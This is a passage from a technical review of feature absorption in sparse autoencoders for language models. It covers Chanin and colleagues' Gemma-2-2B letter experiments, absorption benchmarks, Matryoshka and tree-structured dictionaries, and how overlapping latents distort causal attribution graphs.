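The sparsity penalty falls as δ rises, as long as the child sometimes occurs. Suppose the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, so that p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20. The penalty is then 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption.

Part of this reduction in the sparsity penalty comes from a longer decoder direction. At full absorption the child's direction is f₁ + f₂, which has length √2, and a longer direction needs less activation to make the same contribution. Many autoencoders prevent this by keeping every decoder direction at length 1. The child latent then has to fire at √2 instead of 1, which makes the penalty under full absorption about 0.27. The reduction is smaller, but the penalty is still lower than for the clean pair.

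The proof compares only dictionaries of this form, so full absorption may not be the best solution overall. But it shows that the clean pair, with δ at 0, is never the best, even when it describes the data perfectly.

### Absorption in artificial data

Chanin and colleagues then trained small autoencoders on artificial data, where they knew the true features. Each input was a sum of up to four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, one for each feature, and the autoencoder had four latents. One feature occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each.

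They then let one of the rarer features occur only together with the common one, without changing how often it occurred overall. These are the probabilities in the example above. The parent latent kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the child feature was present, and the child latent's direction became a mixture of the two features. The autoencoder still correctly learned the other two features, which were still independent.

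Absorption can occur without an explicit penalty on activation. Chanin and colleagues also found it in an autoencoder that allows an average of two active latents per input. Absorption leaves room for another latent within that limit, which improves the reconstruction.

Real features vary in strength, so in another run the parent's strength varied around 1. The child latent can't adjust the two features separately, because its direction mixes them in a fixed proportion. The parent latent made up the difference:

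| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. A parent feature at full strength activates its latent at 1.00 by itself but at only 0.22 alongside the child feature. At three-quarters strength alongside the child, it does not activate the latent at all. Someone who read the latent as a measure of the parent feature would conclude that the parent was weak or absent in the last three rows.

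### The word "short" in Gemma-2-2B

The "starts with S" latent (number 6510) and the "short" latent (number 1085) come from the same dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma's layer 3. To find where the letter information was, Chanin and colleagues compared the two latents' decoder directions with the direction of a probe trained to detect words that start with S.

Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so it contributes about as much of the letter direction to "short" as latent 6510 contributes to a word like "sand". In the proof, full absorption gives the child's direction a cosine of 0.71 with the parent's. The value in Gemma is much lower, probably because the "short" latent also encodes a lot about the word's meaning and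 use.

Ablating latent 1085 on "short" reduced the score for the correct letter by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters. No other latent had an effect of even 0.5. This could have been because the model recognises the word "short" and has memorised its spelling. Chanin and colleagues therefore removed the letter direction from latent 1085's decoder direction d:

d′ = d − (d · p)p,

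where p is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. They then ablated only d′, which takes away everything the latent contributes except the letter. The large effect disappeared. The rest of what the latent represents hardly helps Gemma name the first letter, and the label "short" leaves out the one part that does.

This is a detailed study of a single word, but an editing experiment suggests that the problem matters for interventions on other words too. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma outputs by setting the latent for the true letter to 0 and the latent for a new letter to its usual value. This often worked in the best dictionaries, for layers 7 to 9, but the averages included words for which the edit worked completely and words for which it had no effect. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because setting a latent to 0 when it is already at 0 leaves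 the old letter's direction in the activation.

### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption on a larger scale, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter:

1. Train a probe on Gemma's activations to recognise words that start with the letter.
2. Find the main latents for the letter. If the feature has split, for example into lowercase and capital letters, include all of the parts.
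3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
4. For each of these words, estimate how much ablating each active latent would lower the score for the correct letter.
5. Count the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one.
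6. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

The second step excludes ordinary splits from the absorption rate. The fifth step requires evidence that the model uses the absorbing latent. For example, if the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words, the main latents miss 60 of them, and 40 of those pass the fifth step, the absorption rate is 4%. The other 20 misses need another explanation.

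Chanin and colleagues measured the absorption rate in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The rate was higher in the larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per input. It varied widely from letter to letter but showed no clear pattern across layers. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including those they trained for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

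The effect of sparsity fits the proof, since absorption is a way to use fewer latents. In sparse dictionaries, the letter latents make few false detections but miss many words. When more latents are allowed to be active, the letter latents catch more words but also fire on words that start with other letters. No dictionary matched the probe, so a researcher can't get accurate letter latents just by changing the sparsity.

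The true absorption rate is probably higher than the measured one. The measure excludes words where a main latent fires weakly, as in partial absorption, and words where two latents share the letter direction so that neither has a dominant effect. It also stops at layer 17 because it relies on ablations at the word's position, and absorption may well continue in later layers.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They say that any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would have worked about as well as 1.0. This makes it safer to conclude that absorption occurs than to rely on any particular estimate of its rate.

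### Later measurements and what they count

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for autoencoders, replaced the ablation step so that the measurement would work at every layer. They measure how much of the letter direction comes from the main latents (M) and how much from others (A). A word's absorption score is

A / (A + M).

If the main latents contribute 4 units of the letter direction and other latents contribute 6, the score is 0.6. The score is 0 if the main latents account for the whole letter direction in the model's activation, or if the probe misclassifies the word. This version includes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the letter, which the original rate misses. Karvonen and colleagues found that these cases made up most of the absorption in some dictionaries.

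In tests of more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, absorption on Gemma-2-2B fell as the number of active latents rose. It increased with dictionary size for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka autoencoders. This agrees with the earlier results. However, every dictionary was trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less training relative to their size. Results differed for the much smaller Pythia-160M, which the researchers attribute to its weaker knowledge of things like spelling.

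The new score may overcount absorption, which the original rate tends to undercount. With the default settings, any latent outside the main group counts towards A if its decoder direction points even slightly along the letter direction, whether or not the model uses that contribution. Many directions share a limited space, so some will point slightly along the letter direction by accident, and with dozens of active latents these small contributions could add up.

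A more basic problem is that a shared direction doesn't by itself show absorption. If Park and colleagues are right about the geometry of concepts, a latent that correctly represents "bird" has a large component along the "animal" direction even if the "animal" latent never misses a bird. Absorption differs in that the parent latent, here "animal", fires too weakly or not at all. A measure based only on the child's direction can't distinguish the two cases.

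Researchers don't all use the word "absorption" for the same thing either. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study families such as "fruit" with the children "apple", "banana" and "pear". They ask when it is cheaper to use one latent for the whole family than a latent for each child. Each child has the shared family direction plus its own perpendicular part of length α. If k children occur together and each active latent costs λ, separate latents cost λk and reconstruct the input perfectly. A single family latent costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The family latent is cheaper when

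λ > α²k / (k − 1).

They call this absorption, but here the parent absorbs the children, while in Gemma a child absorbs the parent. Their result also doesn't apply to a single word such as "short". If only one child is present, the two options use one latent each and the family latent has the larger error, so it never gives a lower loss. *AbsTopK* (2025) also describes a specific feature merging into a more general latent, although it uses the first-letter test, which is designed to detect the opposite.

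Even studies that use the same benchmark can be hard to compare. *AdaptiveK* (2025) distinguishes the average absorption fraction from a stricter rate that counts only full absorption. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports both for two types of dictionary, with average fractions of 0.22 and 0.24 and full absorption rates of 0.25 and 0.28, all with a spread of 0.16 or 0.17. Under the formula above, a word whose main latents are inactive scores 1, so the average fraction should be at least as high as the full rate. It is lower here, so the two figures must use different criteria or average over words in different ways. The 0.02 difference between the two dictionaries' average fractions also means little with a spread this large.

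Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how much six of the benchmark's measures varied between repeated runs and whether they improved with training, and found serious faults in two. He left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific failure, not general quality, so the audit doesn't show how large a difference in absorption must be to be meaningful.

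The finding that absorption exists has held up better than the exact figures. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found absorption in standard autoencoders for GPT-2 and for Mistral-7B, which has several times as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B. They also tested families of concepts other than first letters on GPT-2. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found absorption in autoencoders trained on images. One of their measures is the probability that a parent latent, such as "tennis", is active when its child, such as "tennis racket", is active. This probability would be 1 without absorption and 0 if absorption were complete. They also found a soft form, in which the parent latent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger.

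*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a problem related to absorption, in which a latent may fail to match its label because the dictionary has too few latents. If one latent has to cover both a parent and a child, its best direction lies between f₁ and f₁ + f₂. With the probabilities from the earlier example, a latent that points along f₁ has an average squared error of 0.050. Tilting it about 13 degrees towards f₂ reduces the error to 0.038. The latent's direction then includes some of the child feature even when only the parent is present. The tilt comes from minimizing the reconstruction error, so relaxing the sparsity penalty doesn't remove it.

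### From implication to exclusion

Absorption changes which combinations of latents occur. The table assumes that the latents are either clean or fully absorbed.

| Input | Clean parent latent | Clean child latent | Absorbed parent latent | Absorbed child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table" | off | off | off | off |
| "sand" | on | off | on | off |
| "short" | on | on | off | on |
| No word | off | on | on | on |

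The child latent never fires without the parent latent when both are clean, but under full absorption the two never fire together, even though the child feature still implies the parent feature. In both cases, one of the four on/off combinations never occurs on real inputs, so the two latents can't vary freely.

A modeller who keeps overlapping variables and adds a constraint therefore has to base the constraint on the latents' behaviour, not their labels. Judging by the labels, the child latent can be on only if the parent latent is on, but "short" turns on the child latent alone. A causal model with that constraint would rule out a state that occurs every time Gemma reads "short", and it would allow both latents to be on, which never happens.

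Another option is to relabel the latents to match the inputs that activate them. Zhang and colleagues, who treat a concept as a set of data points, count the set of inputs that activate a latent as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. On that view, the parent latent represents "starts with S but is not 'short'". The two relabelled features exclude each other by definition, so they could be two values of a single variable, like the small l and capital L. In a real dictionary, though, the new label would have to list every exception, and the exceptions are not known in advance and vary between dictionaries.

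An experimenter can still force both absorbed latents on. The result is

f₁ + (f₂ + f₁) = 2f₁ + f₂,

which contains twice the usual amount of the letter direction. No word produces this activation. The same experiment on clean latents, forcing the missing combination, produces f₂, the child without its parent. The two dictionaries describe the same network and their latents could have the same labels, yet forcing the missing combination tests something different in each.

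Absorbed latents can't produce f₂ at all within their normal range. Any setting of them gives

z₁f₁ + z₂(f₁ + f₂) = (z₁ + z₂)f₁ + z₂f₂.

Latent activations can't be negative, so there is always at least as much f₁ as f₂. The argument for treating latents as separate quantities relied on an experiment with f₂ alone, to test whether the child raises the score for "S" without its parent. After full absorption, a researcher can't run that experiment by setting the two latents and would have to subtract the letter direction from the activation directly.

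Partial absorption is harder to see in a table like this because every on-off combination can occur. In the artificial data with varying parent strength, when both features were present, both latents fired if the parent was strong, and only the child latent fired if it was weaker. Inputs with only the parent or neither feature fill the other two rows. The parent latent's range still depended on the child. In the examples above, it reached 1.00 without the child and no more than 0.22 with it. A researcher who looked only at which latents were on might miss this and conclude that the two could vary independently.

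### Absorption doesn't show that a relation is definitional

It would be convenient if absorption revealed which features depend on each other by definition. A researcher could then look for absorbed pairs and exclude them from the same model, or write a constraint for each. One of the experiments with artificial data shows why this wouldn't work. Chanin and colleagues let the child occur without its parent 5% of the time, so the parent was no longer necessary for the child. They still found partial absorption:

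| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the second row, the parent latent supplies only 0.67 of the parent's direction, so the child latent must supply most of the remaining 0.33. In the last row, the child latent still adds about 0.3 of the parent's direction, although the parent is absent. Absorption now causes an error on these inputs, but they are rare, and the lower activations on the other 95% reduce the training loss by more than this error increases it.

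The artificial features were random directions without meanings, so even when the child never occurred without the parent, this was only because of how Chanin and colleagues generated the data. The training loss depends on how often and how strongly features occur together, not on why they do. Of the pairs "short" and "starts with S", "Paris" and "Europe", and "as/like" and French loan words, only the first is related by definition. But if all three had the same frequencies, strengths and directions, the loss would favor absorbing the parent equally in each.

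The absence of absorption is also a poor test of whether a child implies its parent. If a child is very rare, p₁₁ is small and absorption reduces the sparsity penalty only slightly, even if the child implies its parent by definition. Whether the parent latent misses a particular child also depends on the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found that different dictionaries absorbed different letters.

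Researchers who look for hierarchies in latents' activations face the same difficulty. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) examines pairs in which one feature's activity appears to contain another's. It counts a pair as taxonomic, like "animal" and "bird", if the two features share at least half of their top eight examples. By this test, 99.6% of the 916 pairs in one group and 95.2% of the 3,409 pairs in another were merely predictive, meaning that one feature helped predict where the other would fire. The test is crude, since a real parent's top examples could leave out a particular child, but the results suggest that nested activity is weak evidence of a relation in meaning.

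Absorption can also hide real hierarchies from a search based on which features are active together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counts a feature as a parent if it is usually active when the child is and is also active on many examples without the child. This search found 114,762 parent-child pairs. A fully absorbed parent would fail the first condition because it is inactive whenever its child is active. In a dictionary like Gemma's, the search could therefore miss the pair "starts with S" and "short" while keeping pairs that occur together only by accident.

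## Whether better-trained dictionaries remove the overlap

Absorption follows from the loss that autoencoders are trained to minimise, so a different loss might prevent it. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) argue that splitting, absorption and composites such as "red triangle" are "artifacts of myopic training objectives", which simple changes to training can overcome. They say that language models use both general and specific features, and that ordinary autoencoders lose the general ones because the loss favours few active latents. They weren't writing about causal models, but if better training also removed the overlap that causes trouble in those models, researchers could wait for better dictionaries instead of changing the rules about variables.

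### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. The version that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activation without the others, and so did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. Apart from a term that discourages unused latents, the loss is the sum of the five squared errors,

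Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Early latents contribute to every reconstruction, so training pushes them towards features that help on many inputs. Later latents can specialise.

This makes absorption costly. In an ordinary dictionary, absorption leaves the reconstruction perfect. Suppose instead that an inner dictionary contains only the parent latent and an outer one contains both. On the word "short", with a degree of absorption δ, the inner reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ and its squared error is

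‖f₁ + f₂ − (1 − δ)f₁‖² = 1 + δ².

The 1 is there because the inner dictionary has no latent for f₂, and δ² is the cost of absorption. If both dictionaries have a sparsity penalty with coefficient λ, absorption saves λδ in each. It therefore changes the total loss on "short" by

δ² − 2λδ,

which is lowest at δ = λ (for λ up to 1). Without the inner dictionary, the best value was full absorption, δ = 1. If λ is 0.1, the best value is now 0.1, and the parent latent fires at 0.9 on "short" instead of staying silent. This calculation is our own and doesn't apply directly to the Gemma version, which limits the average number of active latents instead of penalising activation. But the inner dictionaries have the same effect there, because they can't rely on later latents to fill a gap.

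Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka autoencoder on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. An ordinary autoencoder showed absorption. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, parent latents kept firing when their children were present, and the decoder directions closely matched the true features.

They found the same contrast in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had a latent of its own. A Matryoshka dictionary of about 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and also had latents for female names, for "Lily" and for "Sue".

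### How much absorption remains

For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared their design with BatchTopK, a standard one that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

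The absorption measure is imperfect, but its faults affect both designs and are unlikely to account for a tenfold difference. The nested design reconstructed activations slightly less well and took about 50% longer to train. Giving the full dictionary more weight in the loss improved Gemma's predictions from the reconstructed activations but increased absorption. Using ten nested dictionaries instead of five reduced absorption slightly but made those predictions much worse.

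The benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues supports the main result across seven autoencoder designs. With 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of eight measures, including absorption. Another measure, which resembles the experiment on cities in GPT-2 Small, tests whether copying latents can change the country a model gives for Paris to Japan while leaving the language as French. Matryoshka autoencoders also did best on this measure, but a country doesn't determine its language by definition, so the test provides little evidence about parent and child features.

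Reconstruction quality did not predict absorption well. BatchTopK had the best reconstruction when few latents were active, and Matryoshka came fifth of the seven designs. Matryoshka often lost its advantage over other designs above 200 active latents, and on the much smaller Pythia-160M it no longer led in removing unwanted correlations from a classifier.

It is harder to tell whether the latents match the features that a model really uses. Bussmann and colleagues tested their design on models trained only on chess or Othello, where the state of the board provides known features, and found no clear advantage over other designs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses large artificial datasets with known features, on which Matryoshka latents matched the true features best. That result held when the researchers varied how deep the hierarchy was and how strongly the features were correlated.

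Matryoshka training is now widely used. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Google's Gemma Scope 2 uses it for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to about 262,000 latents per dictionary. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs. Two researchers could therefore start from the same model and get different candidate variables.

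### Hedging in the inner dictionaries

The calculation for "short" kept the parent latent's direction fixed at f₁, but training can change that direction. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka autoencoder are small, so they are especially prone to mixing features in the way *Feature Hedging* describes.

A latent can also mix two correlated features that aren't parent and child. It may represent one feature plus a little of the other if they tend to occur together, or minus a little if they tend to occur apart. A strong sparsity penalty can prevent the mixing when the correlation is positive and weak, but not when one feature (the child) implies the other (the parent). In that case the parent latent is already active whenever the child is present, so adding some of the child's direction doesn't make the latent fire more often.

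To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training both the original and the extended version. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose some of the directions that the new latents represent. The loss was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still exceeded the level expected by chance at 65,536. The innermost dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is severe.

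In one example, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages often use to link to style sheets.

Hedging alters a parent latent's encoder so that the latent responds more strongly when the child is present, while absorption makes it respond less. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes giving the inner dictionaries a smaller weight in the loss, so that the two errors cancel. In artificial data with one parent and three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents.

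The cancellation worked less well when the children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases. With the best single weight, about 0.17, the parent latent still hedged towards the most common child and partly failed to fire on the rarest. Real features vary at least this much in frequency. Even so, in Gemma, with five nested dictionaries, giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved three measures over both ordinary and equally weighted Matryoshka training, and absorption stayed low.

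Hedging is a problem for causal models when someone sets the parent latent. Suppose the latent for mathematics includes some of the directions for algebra and geometry. Turning it on for a text about cookery adds a little of both, even if the latents for algebra and geometry stay at 0. The training text determines this mixture, whereas in the model with constraints the modeller chose which child to add.

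### A tree of latents

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. It arranges the latents in layers and assigns each latent below the top layer a parent in an earlier layer. A child latent keeps its value if its parent is active and is otherwise set to 0. The loss penalizes errors in reconstructing the model's activation from the first layer alone, from the first two layers together, and so on. During training, the method moves unused children to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

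In tests on GPT-2 Small with 24,576 latents, tree-structured autoencoders of two and four layers did about as well as Matryoshka autoencoders on absorption and splitting, and both types did better than a standard design. The trees also reconstructed activations better than either of the other designs. Their main drawback was that more of their latents never fired.

The work also shows why a latent that fires only when its apparent parent does may be unrelated to it in meaning. In one tree, latent 1343 fired mostly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its apparent children responded to special cases of these, including "Monday", but a third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". Latent 1343 was always active on those words too, but only weakly. In another tree, a latent with no recognisable meaning fired on 20% of tokens, so it appeared to be the parent of many unrelated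 latents.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on decoder directions. They train a probe to detect the tokens on which the child latent fires, and both parent and child must be among the five latents in the dictionary whose directions are closest to the probe's. By this test, trees contained substantially more genuine pairs than the other designs, although some pairs still failed. Direction alone isn't enough to identify genuine pairs either, because a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" was closer to the probe for "Monday" than the latent for time was.

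The gate between parent and child latents adds an arrow from parent to child in a causal graph. If an experimenter sets the parent to 0 before the program applies the gate, the child also becomes 0, but setting the child to 0 leaves the parent unchanged. By the interventionist test, the parent is therefore a cause of the child, even though being a word about time doesn't cause a word to be "Monday". The arrow describes the autoencoder, and the language model may have no corresponding mechanism.

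### Encoding what is left over

Matching pursuit takes a different approach. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents from the same activation, but Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, compute them one at a time:

1. Find the decoder direction that best matches the activation.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
3. Find the direction that best matches the remainder, and repeat.

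After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used. If the general feature is subtracted first, the next latent can represent what distinguishes the special case, much like the perpendicular offset from "animal" to "bird".

On artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each, ordinary autoencoders showed absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders avoided it, but the directions they learned for sibling features pointed partly away from each other, while the true directions didn't. Only matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the relations between siblings. It did this when siblings had low to moderate similarity, but its results worsened when they were very similar.

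This success didn't carry over to GPT-2 Small. Cao and colleagues found that matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction among the designs they tested, but it did worse than the standard autoencoder on absorption and splitting, and its latents were harder to interpret. *SynthSAEBench* likewise found that matching pursuit was best at reconstruction but not at matching the true features.

Choosing latents in sequence gives a parent and an offset only if the dictionary has learned the offset as a separate direction. Suppose a dictionary instead contains f₁ for "starts with S" and the combined direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2 for "short". The activation f₁ + f₂ has a dot product of 1 with the first and √2 with the second, so matching pursuit picks the combined direction. This leaves no residual, so the parent latent f₁ never fires. Costa and colleagues present the matching pursuit design as a way to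 study hierarchical features, not as a superior autoencoder, and warn that it may suit other kinds of structure poorly.

### Curing absorption restores the implication

If training worked perfectly, the "starts with S" latent would fire on every word beginning with S. The "short" latent would then never fire without it on real text, and this missing combination is again the one that the meanings of the labels rule out. Tests for absorption count this result as a success, and the tree enforces it.

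Better training can increase the number of logically overlapping pairs. If an ordinary dictionary has split "starts with L" completely into latents for a small l and a capital L, a single variable can represent both. But nested training aims to keep the general latent alongside its special cases. For example, the dictionary for children's stories had latents for female words, female names and "Lily". If "Lily" always refers to a girl rather than a flower, only four of the eight combinations of these three features are possible.

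Better-trained dictionaries remove some overlap. Colour and shape can vary independently, so a latent for "red triangle" overlaps with "red" only because the autoencoder has combined two features. Matryoshka training reduces this. In one comparison, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of their largest dictionaries. It explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK and 42% for Matryoshka, which suggests that the Matryoshka latents shared less information. Overlap that comes from combining independent features is therefore a training defect, but the overlap between "short" and "starts with S" isn't, because the word "short" starts with S however the autoencoder is trained.

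A better-trained dictionary is still more useful for experiments. Its labels fit better, and if the child latent's direction is f₂ instead of f₁ + f₂, a researcher can again set the child without the parent, although no word has that combination.

### What to do with a parent and child that both work

The simplest solution is to use features from only one level of detail. Matryoshka autoencoders make this easy for general features, because a researcher can use the first few thousand latents as a separate dictionary. These latents reconstruct activations less well than an ordinary dictionary of the same size, and hedging affects them most. A small dictionary may also still mix levels, because training puts common features early, and a common child feature can appear alongside its parent. The later latents can't serve as a separate detailed dictionary, because they were trained to reconstruct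 activations only in combination with the earlier ones.

A researcher could also keep one level of a feature tree by replacing a parent and its children with a single variable. Cao and colleagues found that children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so the variable could have one value for each child, one for when the parent fires without any child, and one for when none of them fires. This would lose the cases where two children fire together, so the researcher should check whether those cases matter for the output.

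Coding the child as a departure from its parent keeps two variables without the contradiction. This is the best choice for testing whether the network uses the distinguishing part separately, but it requires the child latent's direction to be an offset from the parent's. The measured cosines don't show that the trees learned such offsets. Parents and children that fitted the hierarchy had an average absolute cosine of 0.044 in the trees, which is close to perpendicular, but the standard autoencoder had 0.060, and two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions average about 0.03. This coding also makes the graph harder to read, since people are more likely to recognise "short" than a difference from other S-words.

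Someone who wants to report results under the ordinary labels can keep both features, a child C and its parent P, and add the constraint C ≤ P. The constraint fits a dictionary trained to reduce absorption much better than an absorbed one, but if P and C stood for latents, any remaining absorption would still break it for some words. The tree's links can't simply be copied as constraints between features, because its gates guarantee only how latents behave. For example, copying the link between latent 1343 and its political child would mean that no text could mention Republicans without mentioning time. Someone still has to read the examples for each pair and decide whether the child's meaning implies the parent's.

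## Errors that overlapping features cause in causal graphs

Overlap between two latents can distort a causal graph in ways that are harder to notice than the overlap itself. Anyone can see from the word that "short" implies "starts with S", but a distorted graph still looks like a list of causes with measured effects. The kind of distortion depends on how researchers compute those effects.

### How researchers build the graphs

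Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M and treated the latents as part of the model. Each node in their graphs is either a latent at some position in the text or the reconstruction error left there. To study how the model matches verbs to subjects, they used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The output m was the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a node a is

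m(first prompt | do(a = its value in the second prompt)) − m(first prompt).

They estimated these effects from gradients because running the model separately for every node would take too long. They then averaged the effects over many prompts and kept the nodes whose average effect was above a threshold.

An edge from node u to node d represents u's effect on the output through d. If changing u to its new value lowers d by 2, and each unit of d raises the output by 0.3, the edge has an effect of −0.6. If u also affects d through intermediate nodes, the method subtracts the effect that passes through them.

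Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead draw a graph for a single prompt, which they call an attribution graph. They replace autoencoders with cross-layer transcoders, which imitate the model's MLPs (the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time). A transcoder's hidden units are also latents, but each one reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of several. The nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

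A = a_s w,

where a_s is the source's activation and w is the strength of the connection. A source with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1 to the target. The contributions simply add up because the method holds fixed the attention patterns, which determine where the model copies information from. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added attention patterns to the graphs.

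### One effect divided between two latents

Absorption can change which latent appears to be the cause. The following calculation is our own, based on the absorption model of Chanin and colleagues, where δ is the degree of absorption. When both features are present, the parent latent contributes (1 − δ)f₁ to the activation and the child latent contributes f₂ + δf₁. Suppose the output reads only the parent's direction, as the score for "S" might:

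Y = f₁ · x.

Y is 1 before any ablation. Ablating the parent latent reduces Y by 1 − δ, to δ. Ablating the child latent instead reduces Y by δ, to 1 − δ.

| δ | Loss from ablating the parent latent | Loss from ablating the child latent | Loss from ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows differ only in the dictionary. In each one, the network's activation is f₁ + f₂ and its output depends on f₁. Yet a researcher using the first dictionary would report that "starts with S" causes the answer, while one using the last would report that "short" does.

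The losses in any one row are real effects of ablating those latents. The mistake is to attribute them to the features in the labels. A loss from the child latent could also mean that the output really does read the child's direction. Suppose

Y = α(f₁ · x) + β(f₂ · x).

Ablating the parent latent then lowers the output by α(1 − δ), and ablating the child latent lowers it by β + αδ. If each ablation lowers the output by 0.5, the output may depend equally on both features with no absorption (α = β = 0.5, δ = 0), or it may depend only on the letter, with half of the letter feature absorbed into the child latent (α = 1, β = 0, δ = 0.5).

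Ablating the parent latent on a word that has only the parent feature can distinguish the two cases. On "sand", this lowers the output by α, which is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. Real words differ in more than one feature and real outputs aren't exactly linear, so the comparison would need many words, but it wouldn't need a new dictionary.

### A general latent missing from some prompts

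Attribution graphs show only active latents by default. Under full absorption, the graph for "sand" has a node for "starts with S" and the graph for "short" doesn't. Someone comparing the graphs might conclude that the model uses different mechanisms to spell the two words. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* suggests that the general latent represents only the words that specific latents don't cover. If so, the graph for "short" is accurate in omitting the node.

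Ameisen and colleagues recognise both splitting and absorption as limitations of their method. Absorption can produce, in their example, a latent that responds to US cities except New York and Los Angeles. To look for splitting, they wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No latent was active on all twelve, and larger transcoders had less general latents. This is good evidence that no single node represents "about to say 'during'", but it doesn't separate splitting from absorption, since either would leave a latent inactive on some of the prompts. A smaller transcoder might have more general latents, but it would capture less of what the model does.

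Averaging over prompts hides the gap. Suppose a researcher tests 100 words that start with S. The parent latent, "starts with S", fires on 80 of them, and each of the other 20 has its own latent that has fully absorbed the letter. Ablating the relevant latent has an effect of 1 on every word. Averaged over all 100 words, the effect is 0.8 for the parent latent and 0.01 for each of the others. With a threshold of 0.1, the graph contains only the parent latent, and a reader would assume that it explains all 100 words. A gap of 20% is plausible, since according to Shi and colleagues, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 in the dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested.

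### Small effects lost in pruning

Splitting a feature into several latents can remove it from the graph. A single latent with an average effect of 1 across prompts passes a threshold of 0.1. If 20 equally common, mutually exclusive latents replace it, each is active on 5% of the prompts and has an average effect of 0.05. All 20 fall below the threshold, even though whichever latent is active on a given prompt has an effect of 1 there.

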